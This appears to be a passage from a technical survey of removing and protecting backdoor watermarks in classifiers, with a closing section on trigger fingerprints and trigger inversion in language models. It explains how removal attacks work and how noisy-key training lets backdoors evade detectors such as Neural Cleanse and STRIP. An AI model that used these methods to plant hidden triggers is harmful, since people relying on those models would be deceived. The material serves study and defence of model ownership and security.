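WILD preserved more accuracy than the higher learning rate did. The Unrelated watermark was the hardest to remove, probably because its keys have no ordinary object underneath the pattern. Whether 16% counts as removal depends on the threshold, and published estimates of that threshold for such keys on CIFAR-10 range from 9.3% to 52%.

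With half as many images, the same version of WILD left 48% of Content's keys working. A version with a different distance measure left 97% working. A third, which trains a second network to tell covered images from clean ones by their features, left only 3% but lowered clean accuracy by five points. REFIT was also inconsistent. With 10,000 images it needed the higher learning rate to remove Content, but with 5,000 the lower rate left 2% of the keys working and the higher rate left 13%. A thief would find it hard to rely on methods whose results change this much between similar settings.

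### Forgetting the whole task and relearning it

Zhu and colleagues' method, SEAM, makes the model forget everything and then retrains it on only the ordinary task. On CIFAR-10, the forgetting step uses 50 clean images. SEAM gives each one a random wrong label, draws new labels every epoch, and trains until the model classifies fewer than 20% of the images correctly. It then retrains the model on correctly labelled images, usually 10% of the training set, and can stop once clean accuracy returns to 97% of its original value.

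To explain why training on clean images affects an unknown trigger, Zhu and colleagues approximate the network by a linear model. Let φ(x) describe how the answer to input x changes when each parameter changes slightly. If the thief trains on images F with labels y, the total squared change in the answers to some other inputs X is

‖φ(X) φ(F)ᵀ [φ(F) φ(F)ᵀ + λI]⁻¹ r‖², with r = y − f(F)

The product φ(X) φ(F)ᵀ measures the overlap between the two sets, meaning how much a parameter change that affects F also affects X. The constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The residual r is the gap between the labels and the model's current answers. With correct labels r is almost zero, which is why plain fine-tuning has so little effect. Wrong labels make r as large as possible. A larger residual doesn't guarantee more forgetting, because its direction also matters, but an experiment by Zhu and colleagues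 supports the general idea. As they raised the share of wrong labels among 1,000 clean images, clean accuracy and attack success both fell almost to zero, and attack success fell slightly faster.

Relearning then works better for inputs that overlap with the clean images. Ordinary test images overlap with them more than images with a trigger do, so the model recovers its ordinary task while the backdoor mostly stays forgotten. Relearning is also quick, because forgetting mainly changes the layers near the output.

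SEAM lowered attack success from 100% to 2.1% on a CIFAR-10 model with the reflection backdoor, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.1%. SEAM also needs little data. The table gives fidelity on CIFAR-10 against another backdoor, TrojanNet. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model, then trains the original to imitate the copy.

| Clean data, as a share of the training set | SEAM | NAD |
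|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 81% |
| 1% | 89% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 19% |

A network trained from scratch on 10% of the CIFAR-10 data reached only 71.8% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for one repaired by SEAM, so a thief with that much data still gains a lot by stealing a model. However, these backdoors were malicious, and their makers had no particular reason to tie them to the model's ordinary task.

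### Entanglement

Watermark owners do have a reason, because a watermark that stands apart from the ordinary task doesn't survive model extraction. Jia and colleagues show this with a tiny network. It takes two numbers x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1 in ordinary use, and should answer "yes" when their sum exceeds 1. The owner also wants it to answer "yes" whenever x₂ = −1, which never happens in ordinary use. With R(z) = max(0, z), a network that does both answers "yes" when this score is positive:

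R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1

On ordinary inputs the score equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, as it should. At x₂ = −1 it equals x₁, so the watermark works. A thief who trains a copy on only ordinary queries gets a score of roughly 0.96x₁ + 1.08R(x₂) − 1. At x₂ = −1 this is never more than −0.04, so the copy outputs "no". The owner's network used the same neurons for both tasks, but the ordinary queries contained no information about the watermark.

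Entanglement is the similarity between the model's internal representations of keys and of ordinary inputs. If it is high, a copy that learns to handle ordinary images also learns much of what it needs to recognise the keys. EWE encourages this with the soft nearest neighbour loss, which it calculates from the representations h of N images, some of them keys and the rest ordinary images of the target class:

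−(1/N) Σᵢ log [Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²/T) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖²/T)]

For each image i, j runs over the other members of i's group and k over every image except i. T controls how much weight distant images get. When the two groups form separate clusters, the fraction is near 1 and the loss is near 0. When two groups of equal size mix completely, the fraction is about one half and the loss is about 0.69. EWE trains the model to make this loss large.

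*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measures entanglement directly. Its score is the lowest cosine similarity, across layers, between the average representation of the keys and that of ordinary images. In the paper's tests, watermarks and backdoors with higher scores survived extraction better, and survival dropped sharply below a score of about 0.3. On a copy extracted from a CIFAR-10 model with 25,000 queries, 99.65% of EWE's keys still worked, compared with the average of 38% that Jia and colleagues reported for their own extracted copies.

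Entanglement also makes a watermark harder to remove from the stolen model itself. Pruning fails because there is no separate group of neurons to delete. Inversion is less reliable because the model represents the keys much like ordinary members of the target class, so the class may not stand out and the search may return ordinary features. Forgetting tends not to last because, once the thief retrains the model to recognise the target class, the model tends to assign keys with similar representations to that class again.

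Xiao and colleagues support this with a theorem about φ(X) φ(F)ᵀ, the overlap in SEAM's formula. For simple fully connected networks, they prove that the overlap between keys and ordinary images is at least their entanglement score times the number of pairs. Earlier research had linked a large overlap to resistance against removal. The theorem alone doesn't establish that resistance, because a large overlap also means that training on wrong labels disturbs the keys more. Whether the keys recover depends on the relearning step, which has to be tested experimentally.

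### WRK: scrambling the space around ordinary images

Even an entangled key is usually an ordinary image with a pattern added and a different label. The model must therefore have a decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, between the original image and the altered one. Xiao and colleagues designed the Watermark Removal Attack (WRK) to move that boundary in models with entangled watermarks, without recovering the pattern.

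The thief needs the model's parameters and a small set of correctly labelled images. From some of these, WRK makes heavily altered versions,

x̃ = clip(x + ε·sign(∇ₓℓ))

The gradient ∇ₓℓ gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the model's loss. WRK moves every pixel a fixed distance ε in that direction and clips the result to valid pixel values. It then gives each altered image a label drawn at random from all the classes.

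Adversarial training, a common way to make models robust, also trains on altered images, but it uses smaller changes and correct labels, so the decision boundary moves only slightly. WRK uses large changes because watermark patterns can be large and varied, and random labels because they force the boundary to move further. If WRK's altered images land in the region where the watermark keys lie, the model can no longer assign that whole region to the target class. The unaltered images stay in the training set with their true labels, which protects accuracy on the ordinary task.

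WRK also resets the output layer, which turns the model's final features into class scores, and discourages it from returning to its old values. The whole model then trains to minimise

E[ℓ(y, f(x))] + α⟨θ, θ₀⟩

The first term is the average loss over the clean and altered images. In the second, θ holds the output layer's current weights and θ₀ its original ones. The inner product multiplies each weight by its old value and sums the results, so it is large and positive when the new layer resembles the old one. Minimising it pushes the new layer away from the connections that once led from the keys' features to the target class. The term can fall without limit as the weights grow, so α has to be small enough for the classification loss to outweigh it. This step comes from an earlier defence, feature shift tuning (FST).

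### Results against four watermarks

Xiao and colleagues tested WRK on four watermarks: EWE, MEA-Defender, margin-based watermarking (MBW) and Blend. EWE and MEA-Defender are meant to survive extraction, and MBW uses only ten keys. Blend, which is unrelated to the Blind scheme, is an ordinary backdoor that mixes a pattern into the image. The thief had 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, or 2,500 images.

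The eight earlier methods include three based on inversion (Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and BTI-DBF) and two based on pruning (fine-pruning and CLP). The other three, NAD, SEAM and FST, rely on further training. Each entry gives clean accuracy and then the share of keys still working, averaged over five runs:

| Method | EWE | MBW | MEA-Defender | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 92.0% / 99.9% | 73.8% / 100% | 85.9% / 96.5% | 93.6% / 99.9% |
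| Neural Cleanse | Found no suspicious class | 71.3% / 0% | 86.2% / 47.7% | 92.8% / 2.2% |
| I-BAU | 90.4% / 100% | 73.2% / 0% | 85.1% / 76.0% | 92.2% / 13.2% |
| BTI-DBF | 90.2% / 12.7% | 78.8% / 8% | 84.5% / 32.2% | 91.7% / 78.0% |
| CLP | 90.2% / 95.6% | 76.6% / 60% | 84.8% / 95.6% | 91.6% / 64.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 89.9% / 100% | 72.5% / 80% | 83.7% / 89.5% | 91.5% / 89.1% |
| NAD | 91.8% / 100% | 71.9% / 10% | 84.8% / 74.6% | 91.6% / 76.4% |
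| SEAM | 90.5% / 22.9% | 81.5% / 0% | 84.1% / 64.6% | 91.6% / 87.6% |
| FST | 90.0% / 23.6% | 83.2% / 6% | 86.1% / 6.8% | 92.5% / 57.5% |
| WRK | 91.4% / 8.8% | 82.5% / 4% | 85.5% / 7.6% | 92.4% / 9.8% |

Only WRK left fewer than 10% of the keys working in each of the four models, and it lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.15 points. Every other method either left at least 47% of the keys working for at least one watermark or never started on EWE. WRK's consistency matters to a thief who doesn't know which scheme the owner used. The MBW model's accuracy rose after WRK because the fine-tuning could use data augmentation and the original training couldn't.

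WRK wasn't the best method against every watermark. Neural Cleanse reduced Blend to 2.2%, compared with 9.8% for WRK, as one might expect when a single pattern leads many images to one class. FST did slightly better than WRK on MEA-Defender and preserved more accuracy. Neural Cleanse, I-BAU and SEAM all reduced MBW to zero, compared with 4% for WRK, but with ten keys and five runs that 4% is only two matches out of 50. Dehydra isn't among the eight methods, and in Lu and colleagues' own tests it left almost none of EWE's keys working.

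Xiao and colleagues write that WRK brings every watermark below the level found in unmarked models. Their figures support this for EWE, where an unmarked model matches 17.5% of the keys, and for MBW, where it matches 10%. But unmarked models match only 1.0% of MEA-Defender's keys and 1.5% of Blend's, so WRK leaves several times as many matches as chance would produce, which may be enough to prove ownership.

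The results also give mixed support for entanglement. It seems to have protected EWE against pruning and NAD, but SEAM, FST and BTI-DBF all removed most of that watermark. SEAM was much less effective against Blend, even though Blend had survived extraction on only about 40% of its keys. Surviving extraction therefore doesn't reliably predict surviving every kind of removal.

WRK's two steps contribute differently depending on the watermark. These are the shares of keys still working on CIFAR-10 when Xiao and colleagues used each step alone:

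| Steps used | EWE | MBW | MEA-Defender | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images with random labels | 12.3% | 0% | 72.2% | 45.2% |
| Output layer pushed away from its old weights | 23.6% | 6% | 6.8% | 57.5% |
| Both | 8.8% | 4% | 7.6% | 9.8% |

The altered images account for most of WRK's effect on EWE, while the change to the output layer accounts for all of its effect on MEA-Defender. Removing Blend requires both, perhaps because a pattern spread over the entire image differs too much from WRK's alterations.

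A thief can also run WRK on an extracted copy. On copies of the CIFAR-10 models, it left 5.9% of EWE's keys working, 4.8% of MEA-Defender's and 2.8% of Blend's. On ImageNette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, with a bigger network and 10% of the training data, it left 10.6% of EWE's keys working and lowered clean accuracy from 86.4% to 84.4%. All these watermarks use altered images or unusual labels within the model's own domain. Keys from an unrelated source, such as Adi's abstract pictures, needn't lie near any ordinary image, and Xiao and colleagues rely on this in their own class-feature watermarks.

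The attack's effectiveness depends on its settings. In the sensitivity tests, the weakest setting of one parameter left between 31% and 91% of EWE's keys, while the strongest left at most 4% but lowered clean accuracy by about two to four points. For MEA-Defender, the strongest setting cut accuracy to about 80% and still left 9% to 25% of the keys. The main results use different settings for the two watermarks, though the one chosen for MEA-Defender also left only 8.3% of EWE's keys.

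Anyone repeating the attack also has to resolve a conflict in the paper's values for ε and α. The description of the experiments puts ε at about 1.5 and α at about 0.05, but the sensitivity table lists values of ε up to 0.05 and of α up to 1.5. The two labels are probably swapped in the table, since WRK is supposed to use large alterations.

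## Watermarks designed to resist recovery and unlearning

Dehydra depends on three conditions. The parameters must hold recoverable information about the keys, a shared target class must stand out when noise disturbs the model, and ordinary features must dominate the recovered images. Lu and colleagues tested a countermeasure against each condition on CIFAR-10. Each countermeasure kept more of the keys working but made the owner's model less accurate.

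### Three countermeasures and their price

Differential privacy limits how much a training run can depend on any one example. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in a single example, and S is any set of possible trained models, it guarantees that

P[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε · P[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

A smaller ε means that a single example can affect the model less. The owner enforces this limit by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to every update. Lu and colleagues expected the noise to scatter what the model learns about the keys, so Dehydra would recover less of it.

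The owner of a non-fixed-class watermark can hide the target class by adding decoy keys that all share one label. The decoys make that class unusually stable, so Dehydra misclassifies the watermark as fixed-class. It then unlearns images from the decoys' class and does not target the real keys in the other classes.

The third countermeasure is to train on many more keys. Dehydra treats the recovered images with the most typical features as ordinary members of the class and trains the model to keep recognising them. If keys make up a large part of the class, some of these images will resemble keys, so training on them helps preserve the watermark.

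The table covers differential privacy and larger key sets, with the shares of keys converted back from rescaled scores:

| Countermeasure | Watermark | Clean accuracy of the owner's model | Keys still working after Dehydra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Content | 93.8% | 3% |
| None | EWE | 94.0% | 0% |
| None | Adi | 93.9% | 13% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | Content | 79.8% | 70% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | Adi | 77.8% | 27% |
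| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | Content | 57.3% | 100% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | Adi | 53.0% | 46% |
| 1,000 keys | Content | 91.9% | 14% |
| 1,000 keys | EWE | 90.3% | 28% |
| 5,000 keys | Content | 88.5% | 25% |
| 5,000 keys | EWE | 89.4% | 61% |

Differential privacy protects the watermark but makes the model much less accurate. Lu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 40%, but that figure matches only their results at ε = 1. At ε = 6, the loss is 14 to 16 percentage points, which would still be unacceptable for most products. At ε = 1, the protected model is only 53% to 57% accurate, so there is little reason to steal it. In the same paper, an attacker with 1,000 images used extraction to train a copy of an ordinary watermarked model, and the copy's accuracy was not much lower, at 46% to 49%.

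The formal guarantee can't be protecting Adi's keys, either. An unmarked model gives a key its random label about 10% of the time. With ε = 1, adding that key to the training data could raise the chance to at most about 27%, yet the model had learned all the keys before the attack. The stated budget therefore doesn't cover individual keys, perhaps because the owner repeats them much more often than ordinary images. The noise probably helps instead by making everything the model learns less precise.

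Lu and colleagues tested decoys on two watermarks, including Adi, each with 100 real keys. With 200 decoys, both watermarks withstood Dehydra, and about 93% and 97% of their keys still worked afterwards. With 150 decoys, only one withstood it. Lu and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of about three points, the smallest of the three countermeasures relative to the protection gained.

A thief who suspects decoys can skip the search for a target class and unlearn images from every class. Lu and colleagues showed that this removes fixed-class watermarks with a modest loss of accuracy, but they didn't test it as a response to decoys. Three of their runs suggest what would happen, because the decoys in those runs failed to divert Dehydra and it unlearned images from every class. Roughly 16% to 38% of the keys still worked, which was enough to prove ownership in each run. Decoys may therefore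 help an owner even when the thief isn't fooled by them.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a thief facing a larger key set could restore the attack by no longer sorting the recovered images and using real ones to preserve accuracy, but they give no measurements. An owner also needs many keys to get much protection. The largest set in the table is a tenth the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and Content still lost three-quarters of those keys.

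### How many inputs open the watermark

Even with these countermeasures, a thief can remove a watermark without the true keys. A model generalises from the keys as it does from any training example, so it also responds to similar inputs, which Qiu and colleagues call approximate keys. Their method, Specificity-Enhanced Watermarking (SEW), tries to make these as few as possible.

Specificity is how closely an input must match the true key before the watermark responds. To measure it, Qiu and colleagues add random noise to images that carry the key and look for the level at which the watermark is about to fail. They start with a noise level σ of zero and repeatedly update it:

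σ ← σ + (η/n) Σ [p(t) − max p(j)]

The sum runs over n noisy key images. For each image, p(t) is the probability that the model gives the target class, and max p(j) is the highest probability it gives any other class. η sets the step size. While the target class is the most probable, the bracket is positive and σ grows. Once another class is about as probable, the bracket is close to zero and σ settles. The final σ is the watermark's noise tolerance, so a low value means high specificity.

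The ten existing schemes measured on CIFAR-10 had tolerances ranging from 0.037 to 0.386. An ordinary small patch used as a key had a tolerance of 0.357, compared with 0.067 for ordinary images in the same model. A thief's search would therefore find this watermark more easily than the natural features of a class.

### Training on noisy keys with their true labels

In SEW, the owner stamps a random patch of 6 × 6 pixels on 100 images and labels them all with the target class, as in ordinary backdoor training. The owner then adds 100 images that carry a noisy version of the patch and keep their true labels. For example, a ship with the exact patch is labelled "airplane", while a ship with a slightly wrong patch is still labelled "ship". The model has to learn the patch precisely to label both correctly.

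The amount of noise matters. Qiu and colleagues tried fixed levels as well as one that SEW adjusts during training:

| Noise level in training | Watermark accuracy | Noise tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 0.2496 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 0.0457 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0.2134 |
| Adjusted automatically | 100% | 0.0364 |

With too little noise, the two groups of images are nearly identical but have conflicting labels, and the model learns only half of the keys. With too much, the noisy patches are so far from the real one that approximate keys can remain in the wide gap between them. Every 100 training steps, the automatic version measures how much noise ordinary images can withstand and uses that level for the patches. This adds about one second to a 73-second training epoch. Clean accuracy is 92.79%, compared with 93.03% for the same patch without noisy keys.

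Qiu and colleagues also translate the tolerance into a number of approximate keys. They picture all the noisy versions of a key that still work as a ball around the true key. The patch has 6 × 6 pixels with three colour values each, so the ball has 108 dimensions, and its volume is proportional to the 108th power of its radius. SEW reduces the tolerance from 0.3569 to 0.0364, which shrinks the volume by a factor of

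(0.0364 / 0.3569)¹⁰⁸ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸

That is a reduction of about 107 orders of magnitude. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸ but mistakenly calls it "10¹⁰⁸ orders of magnitude". The huge exponent comes mostly from the number of dimensions. If the key were a single pixel with three colour values, the same tenfold drop in tolerance would shrink the volume only about a thousandfold. The volume is also a poor guide to how much longer a thief's search takes, because an optimiser follows the model's gradients towards patches that work instead of picking patches at random from the whole space.

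The attacks themselves are better evidence. The next table gives the share of keys that still work on CIFAR-10 models after three of these attacks, averaged over three runs. MOTH finds small patterns that make the model mistake one class for another, then trains the model to resist them. ISSBA, originally a malicious backdoor, hides a different, almost invisible pattern in each image. MBW is the margin-based scheme from the WRK tests.

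| Watermark | Noise tolerance | Dehydra | MOTH | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW | 0.0364 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| ISSBA | 0.0371 | 4.3% | 79.0% | 85.7% |
| Mark | 0.0467 | 93.0% | 8.7% | 95.7% |
| Adi | 0.0663 | 14.7% | 76.3% | 97.0% |
| MBW | 0.1064 | 23.0% | 37.3% | 98.3% |
| EW | 0.1138 | 88.7% | 62.7% | 97.7% |
| AFS | 0.2244 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 32.0% |
| Unrelated | 0.2702 | 4.7% | 53.7% | 7.3% |
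| Content | 0.3505 | 4.0% | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| SEW's patch without noisy keys | 0.3569 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Noise | 0.3677 | 3.7% | 22.0% | 4.0% |
| EWE | 0.3862 | 4.7% | 20.7% | 95.3% |

After the Dehydra attack, 98.67% of the keys still worked in the model with SEW's extra training, compared with 2.67% in the model without it. Both models use the same patch, target class and loss function, so the noisy keys must account for the difference. SEW is also the only watermark in the table that survived all three attacks almost intact.

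The result also holds on harder tasks. SEW's noisy keys raised the share of keys that survived Dehydra from 15% to 91% on CIFAR-100, and from 30% to 99% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. But on TinyImageNet, FeatureRE left every key working even without SEW, so that comparison provides no evidence about specificity. Fine-tuning and pruning removed SEW from the CIFAR-10 model only after badly damaging its clean accuracy.

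### Does specificity explain the protection?

Qiu and colleagues conclude that higher specificity makes a watermark more robust. The five least specific existing schemes, with a noise tolerance above 0.2, fit this conclusion, as each kept 9% or less of its keys under Dehydra. The other five don't. ISSBA is almost exactly as specific as SEW, yet kept only 4.33% of its keys. EW tolerates three times as much noise as either, yet kept 88.67%. EWE, the least specific scheme, lost nearly all its keys to Dehydra but kept 95% under FeatureRE.

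Qiu and colleagues attribute EW's survival to its training method, which gives large parameters exponentially more influence than small ones. That may be right, although Dehydra removed EW in Lu and colleagues' own tests. Qiu and colleagues also point out that Adi and MBW spread their keys over several target classes, which undermines the assumptions behind a trigger search. They don't explain the ISSBA result.

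A likely reason is that their score measures only tolerance to random noise. ISSBA looks very specific because noise easily masks its faint pattern. But that pattern changes from image to image, and the model has to respond to all the variants. A search can succeed by finding any one of them, however little noise each tolerates. SEW uses only one patch, so the space around its true key is a much better approximation of everything that activates the watermark.

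Low specificity therefore looks like a warning sign, at least for Dehydra, but high specificity doesn't guarantee that a watermark will survive, so owners still need to run the removal tests.

### What SEW costs, and the attacks it has not faced

A watermark that rejects slightly wrong keys also rejects true keys that have been slightly altered. A thief who runs the stolen model as an online service can exploit this by adding noise to every input. When Qiu and colleagues raised the noise level from 0 to 0.05, the share of working keys fell from 100% to 15%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 92.97% to 62.56%, which would make the service nearly worthless.

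They treat this as an acceptable trade-off, but the model they tested had not been trained to handle noisy inputs. A thief could first fine-tune the model on noisy images, which might restore much of the accuracy without making the keys more tolerant of noise. The thief also needs to add only enough noise to bring the watermark below its decision threshold.

This was the only test in which the attacker knew how SEW works. The removal attacks all ran with default settings, which their designers had chosen for other watermarks. According to Qiu and colleagues, SEW makes the model's loss change so steeply around a key that the optimiser gets little useful information. A longer search with many more starting points might still find the patch. An adapted version of Dehydra could also drop its penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, since neighbouring pixels in a random patch usually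 differ a lot.

Qiu and colleagues also did not test WRK or model extraction. SEW's 98.67% is therefore strong evidence that it resists the existing version of Dehydra, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a thief who has read the paper.

### Class-feature watermarks

SEW protects a pattern by making it hard to find. Xiao and colleagues instead use no pattern, because WRK works by moving the boundary between an ordinary image and its altered version. Their class-feature watermark has no altered images. For a CIFAR-10 model, the owner takes 150 pictures from ten CIFAR-100 classes that don't occur in CIFAR-10 and gives them all the same label. The model learns to treat them as one class, although nothing outside the watermark suggests that they belong together.

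A class-feature watermark resembles the Unrelated watermark, which also gives outside images a single label, but it must survive extraction. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) reports that watermarks based on outside images alone failed after extraction on all four datasets and in every type of model tested, including ordinary neural networks. The extracted copies performed the main task well but matched the keys no more often than chance.

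Xiao and colleagues therefore add a fine-tuning stage with the objective

L − λ₁ Σₗ |cos(w̄ₗ, x̄ₗ)| + λ₂ (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ |(hᵢ − hⱼ)V|

The loss L preserves the model's answers on ordinary images and keys. The second term increases entanglement by raising the cosine similarity between w̄ₗ and x̄ₗ, the average representations of keys and ordinary images in layer l. The third term keeps the N keys close together. It measures the difference between hᵢ and hⱼ, the representations of each pair of keys just before the output layer, along V, the main directions in which ordinary images vary. Xiao and colleagues found that extraction and fine-tuning distort the representations mostly along these directions, so keys that differ little along them should move together.

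With neither extra term, 57% of the keys kept their assigned label on an extracted CIFAR-10 copy. Adding only the entanglement term raised this to 92%, so that term accounts for nearly all the improvement in surviving extraction. Adding only the other term raised it to 69%, but made the keys' representations on the copy much more compact.

### Counting keys that move together

That compactness matters because the owner adds the share of keys in their assigned class to the share in one other class, which Xiao and colleagues call the deformation label. When an attack pushes keys out of their assigned class, many of them tend to land in the same new class. In one experiment, WRK reduced the share with the original label from 100% to 19.6%, but the keys' representations still formed a tight cluster.

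Xiao and colleagues use a rule to predict the second label, so that an owner can't pick whichever label best supports their claim after seeing the model's answers. They compare the main direction in which each class's ordinary images vary, and choose the class whose direction is closest to opposite that of the assigned class. They admit that an attack can spread keys over several classes, and advise owners to choose an assigned label with only one likely second label.

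They also guard against false accusations. An unmarked model should spread the outside images over many classes. The owner may make a claim only if a statistical comparison shows that these images are close enough to the model's ordinary data, because images that are too remote could all fall into one class by accident.

The table gives this combined share for five tasks. Xiao and colleagues used two extraction methods, MExMI and ActiveThief, which both select the images to query. CIFAR-20 consists of CIFAR-100 images sorted into 20 broad categories, DBPedia contains text, and Speech Commands contains recordings of spoken words. The owner's models all scored 100% before any attack.

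| Task | Unmarked model | Owner's model after WRK | MExMI copy | MExMI copy after WRK | ActiveThief copy | ActiveThief copy after WRK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.00% | 96.67% | 94.00% | 79.33% | 88.00% | 74.67% |
| CIFAR-20 | 6.67% | 96.67% | 85.33% | 70.67% | 81.33% | 64.67% |
| ImageNette | 11.35% | 95.33% | 86.67% | 76.67% | 83.33% | 73.33% |
| DBPedia | 15.39% | 94.92% | 97.33% | 88.72% | 94.32% | 80.64% |
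| Speech Commands | 8.66% | 95.33% | 95.00% | 82.12% | 94.00% | 79.35% |

WRK barely affects the watermark in the owner's own model. Extraction followed by WRK does more damage, but the resulting copies still match far more keys than unmarked models do. Xiao and colleagues claim in the abstract that at least 70.15% of the keys survive this combination. The claim is wrong for CIFAR-20, where the ActiveThief copy fell to 64.67%. The error makes little practical difference, because that copy still matches 97 of the 150 keys, while an unmarked model matches 10 (6.67%).

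Counting the second label makes the results look somewhat better than plain watermark accuracy would. Counting only the assigned label, between 56% and 73% of the keys survived on extracted copies after WRK, and at least 92% survived in the owner's models. EWE, MEA-Defender and Blend all fell below 23% after WRK, even when the second label was counted.

Watermarking lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.35 points on four of the tasks and by 2.7 points on ImageNette. Xiao and colleagues attribute the ImageNette drop to entangling outside images with high-resolution photographs. A thief would also struggle to filter out the owner's queries, since the better of two anomaly detectors reached an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.66.

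### The missing test

Xiao and colleagues tried nine other removal methods on CIFAR-10, and all of them left at least 96% of the keys working in the owner's model. On the MExMI copy, Neural Cleanse and BTI-DBF each left 72.67% of the keys working, slightly fewer than WRK did.

The nine attacks did not include Dehydra, the most obvious threat to this design. Four of the nine look for a pattern added to ordinary images or disturb the areas around them, and a class-feature watermark has no such pattern. The other five prune neurons or retrain the model to forget, which entanglement is meant to withstand. Dehydra synthesises whole images. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it removed every key of the Unrelated watermark, the closest relative of this one, and lowered accuracy by one point. Dehydra's search for a target class also relies on unusually varied images sharing a single label, as they do in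 this design. The entanglement and clustering terms may make the keys harder to unlearn than those of Unrelated, but this needs to be tested.

A thief who knows the design could also try a simpler attack, such as collecting varied outside pictures and training the model to give them scattered labels. Xiao and colleagues tested an adversary who adds a second watermark, and at least 92.7% of the original keys still worked. They did not test one who attacks the outside images directly.

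The extraction results also depend on the queries. Both methods used ordinary images and outside images, but none of the outside images came from the classes that supplied the keys. The copy may have learned part of the watermark from those outside images, which would help explain why more than half of the keys survived even without the extra training terms. If a thief queried only ordinary images, the copy might inherit less of the watermark.

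### The same recipe for a malicious backdoor

Any technique that hides a watermark from someone who steals a model can also hide a malicious trigger from a customer who uses one. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that making triggers more specific could enable "more covert backdoors". They say they control access to their code and state its intended use, and they call for more work on detection, auditing and governance.

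In their own experiments, the patterns that Neural Cleanse recovered from a model with SEW were almost indistinguishable from those from a clean model, so a customer would see nothing suspicious. They also trained text classifiers to respond to the phrase "I love watermarking" and tested them with STRIP, a tool that mixes each input with other text and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously constant. STRIP could separate inputs with the phrase from ordinary ones before the noisy-key training, but not reliably afterwards. A saboteur could hide a backdoor in the same way with only 100 extra training examples and about one second per epoch.

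High specificity is a drawback for saboteurs who rely on physical triggers. A sticker on a stop sign has to work in rain, at odd angles and through a low-quality camera, so a backdoor that requires an exact match would often fail. A saboteur who submits digital files can reproduce the trigger perfectly. The customer's remaining option is to add noise to every input, which would reduce accuracy as severely as it would for a thief.

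Cryptography allows even stronger concealment in principle. *LoRo-Mark* (2026), which proposes a watermark for AI agents, draws on a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues. They showed that a malicious trainer can add a component that checks digital signatures, so that the backdoor activates only for an input with a valid signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key, however many queries they send. They also showed that a backdoor can be hidden from inspectors who have the parameters, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is computationally hard. Hiding a backdoor doesn't by itself prevent its removal, since retraining can destroy a backdoor that nobody has found.

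A customer might want to remove a saboteur's backdoor but keep the owner's watermark. *BackFlush* (2026) attempts this for language models with a bounded loss meant to limit changes to the parameters behind the watermark, and reports that it removes backdoors and preserves watermarks. But backdoors and watermarks differ mainly in who planted them and why, which the parameters don't show. If a saboteur builds a backdoor the same way as a watermark, a cleaning method that preserves the watermark may also preserve the backdoor.

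## Triggers and ownership fingerprints in language models

The classifiers discussed so far choose each answer from a short, fixed list of classes. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each token from a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. An owner can plant a backdoor in a language model too, but a thief trying to find it has no short list of classes to search.

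### A secret prompt and its response

Language model researchers call a secret prompt and its expected response a fingerprint. As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MEraser*, many of these fingerprints are backdoor watermarks. To take an invented example, an owner might train a model to answer "Which bird guards the copper gate?" with "Nineteen lanterns". If a suspicious service gives the same answer, the owner has evidence of copying.

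Such evidence is needed because developers sometimes build on somebody else's model without saying so. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) mentions one case, Llama3-V, which its developers withdrew in 2024 after members of the public compared its answers with those of the original model.

Three designs recur in the tests below:

- IF-SFT uses strange prompts made of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, which all lead to one response.
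- UTF builds its prompts and its response from tokens that the model rarely saw in training.
- HashChain, also known as Chain&Hash, uses natural-looking questions and picks a separate response for each with a cryptographic hash function.

IF-SFT and UTF therefore resemble fixed-class watermarks, while HashChain resembles a non-fixed-class one. Owners can also combine fingerprints. In *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) train 28 separate triggers and switch each one on or off in each customer's copy. This gives about 268 million codes, so the owner can tell which customer leaked a copy.

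### Why trigger inversion struggles with text

Neural Cleanse can adjust pixels gradually, but a search over text has to replace one token with another, and the loss may jump. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible triggers of k tokens at about 30,000ᵏ, or 27 trillion for three tokens.

The thief doesn't know the answer either, and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token answers. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts and produce several tokens in the right order, and one wrong token can change the tokens after it.

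In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested methods that search for the trigger and the answer together. They planted a known backdoor in a Llama 2 model and ran four optimisers for 1,000 steps each. The loss settled at around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and answer. On a larger set of models, five such methods reached an average area under the ROC curve of 0.61, not much better than guessing.

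The search is easier when a language model serves as a classifier, because there is again a list of possible target classes. Li and colleagues build up a trigger one token at a time and steer away from words that naturally suggest the target class. *CSO-LLM* (2026) uses a discrete search of this kind and reports much better results than earlier methods, which sometimes recovered the one-token trigger "mb" but did far worse on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

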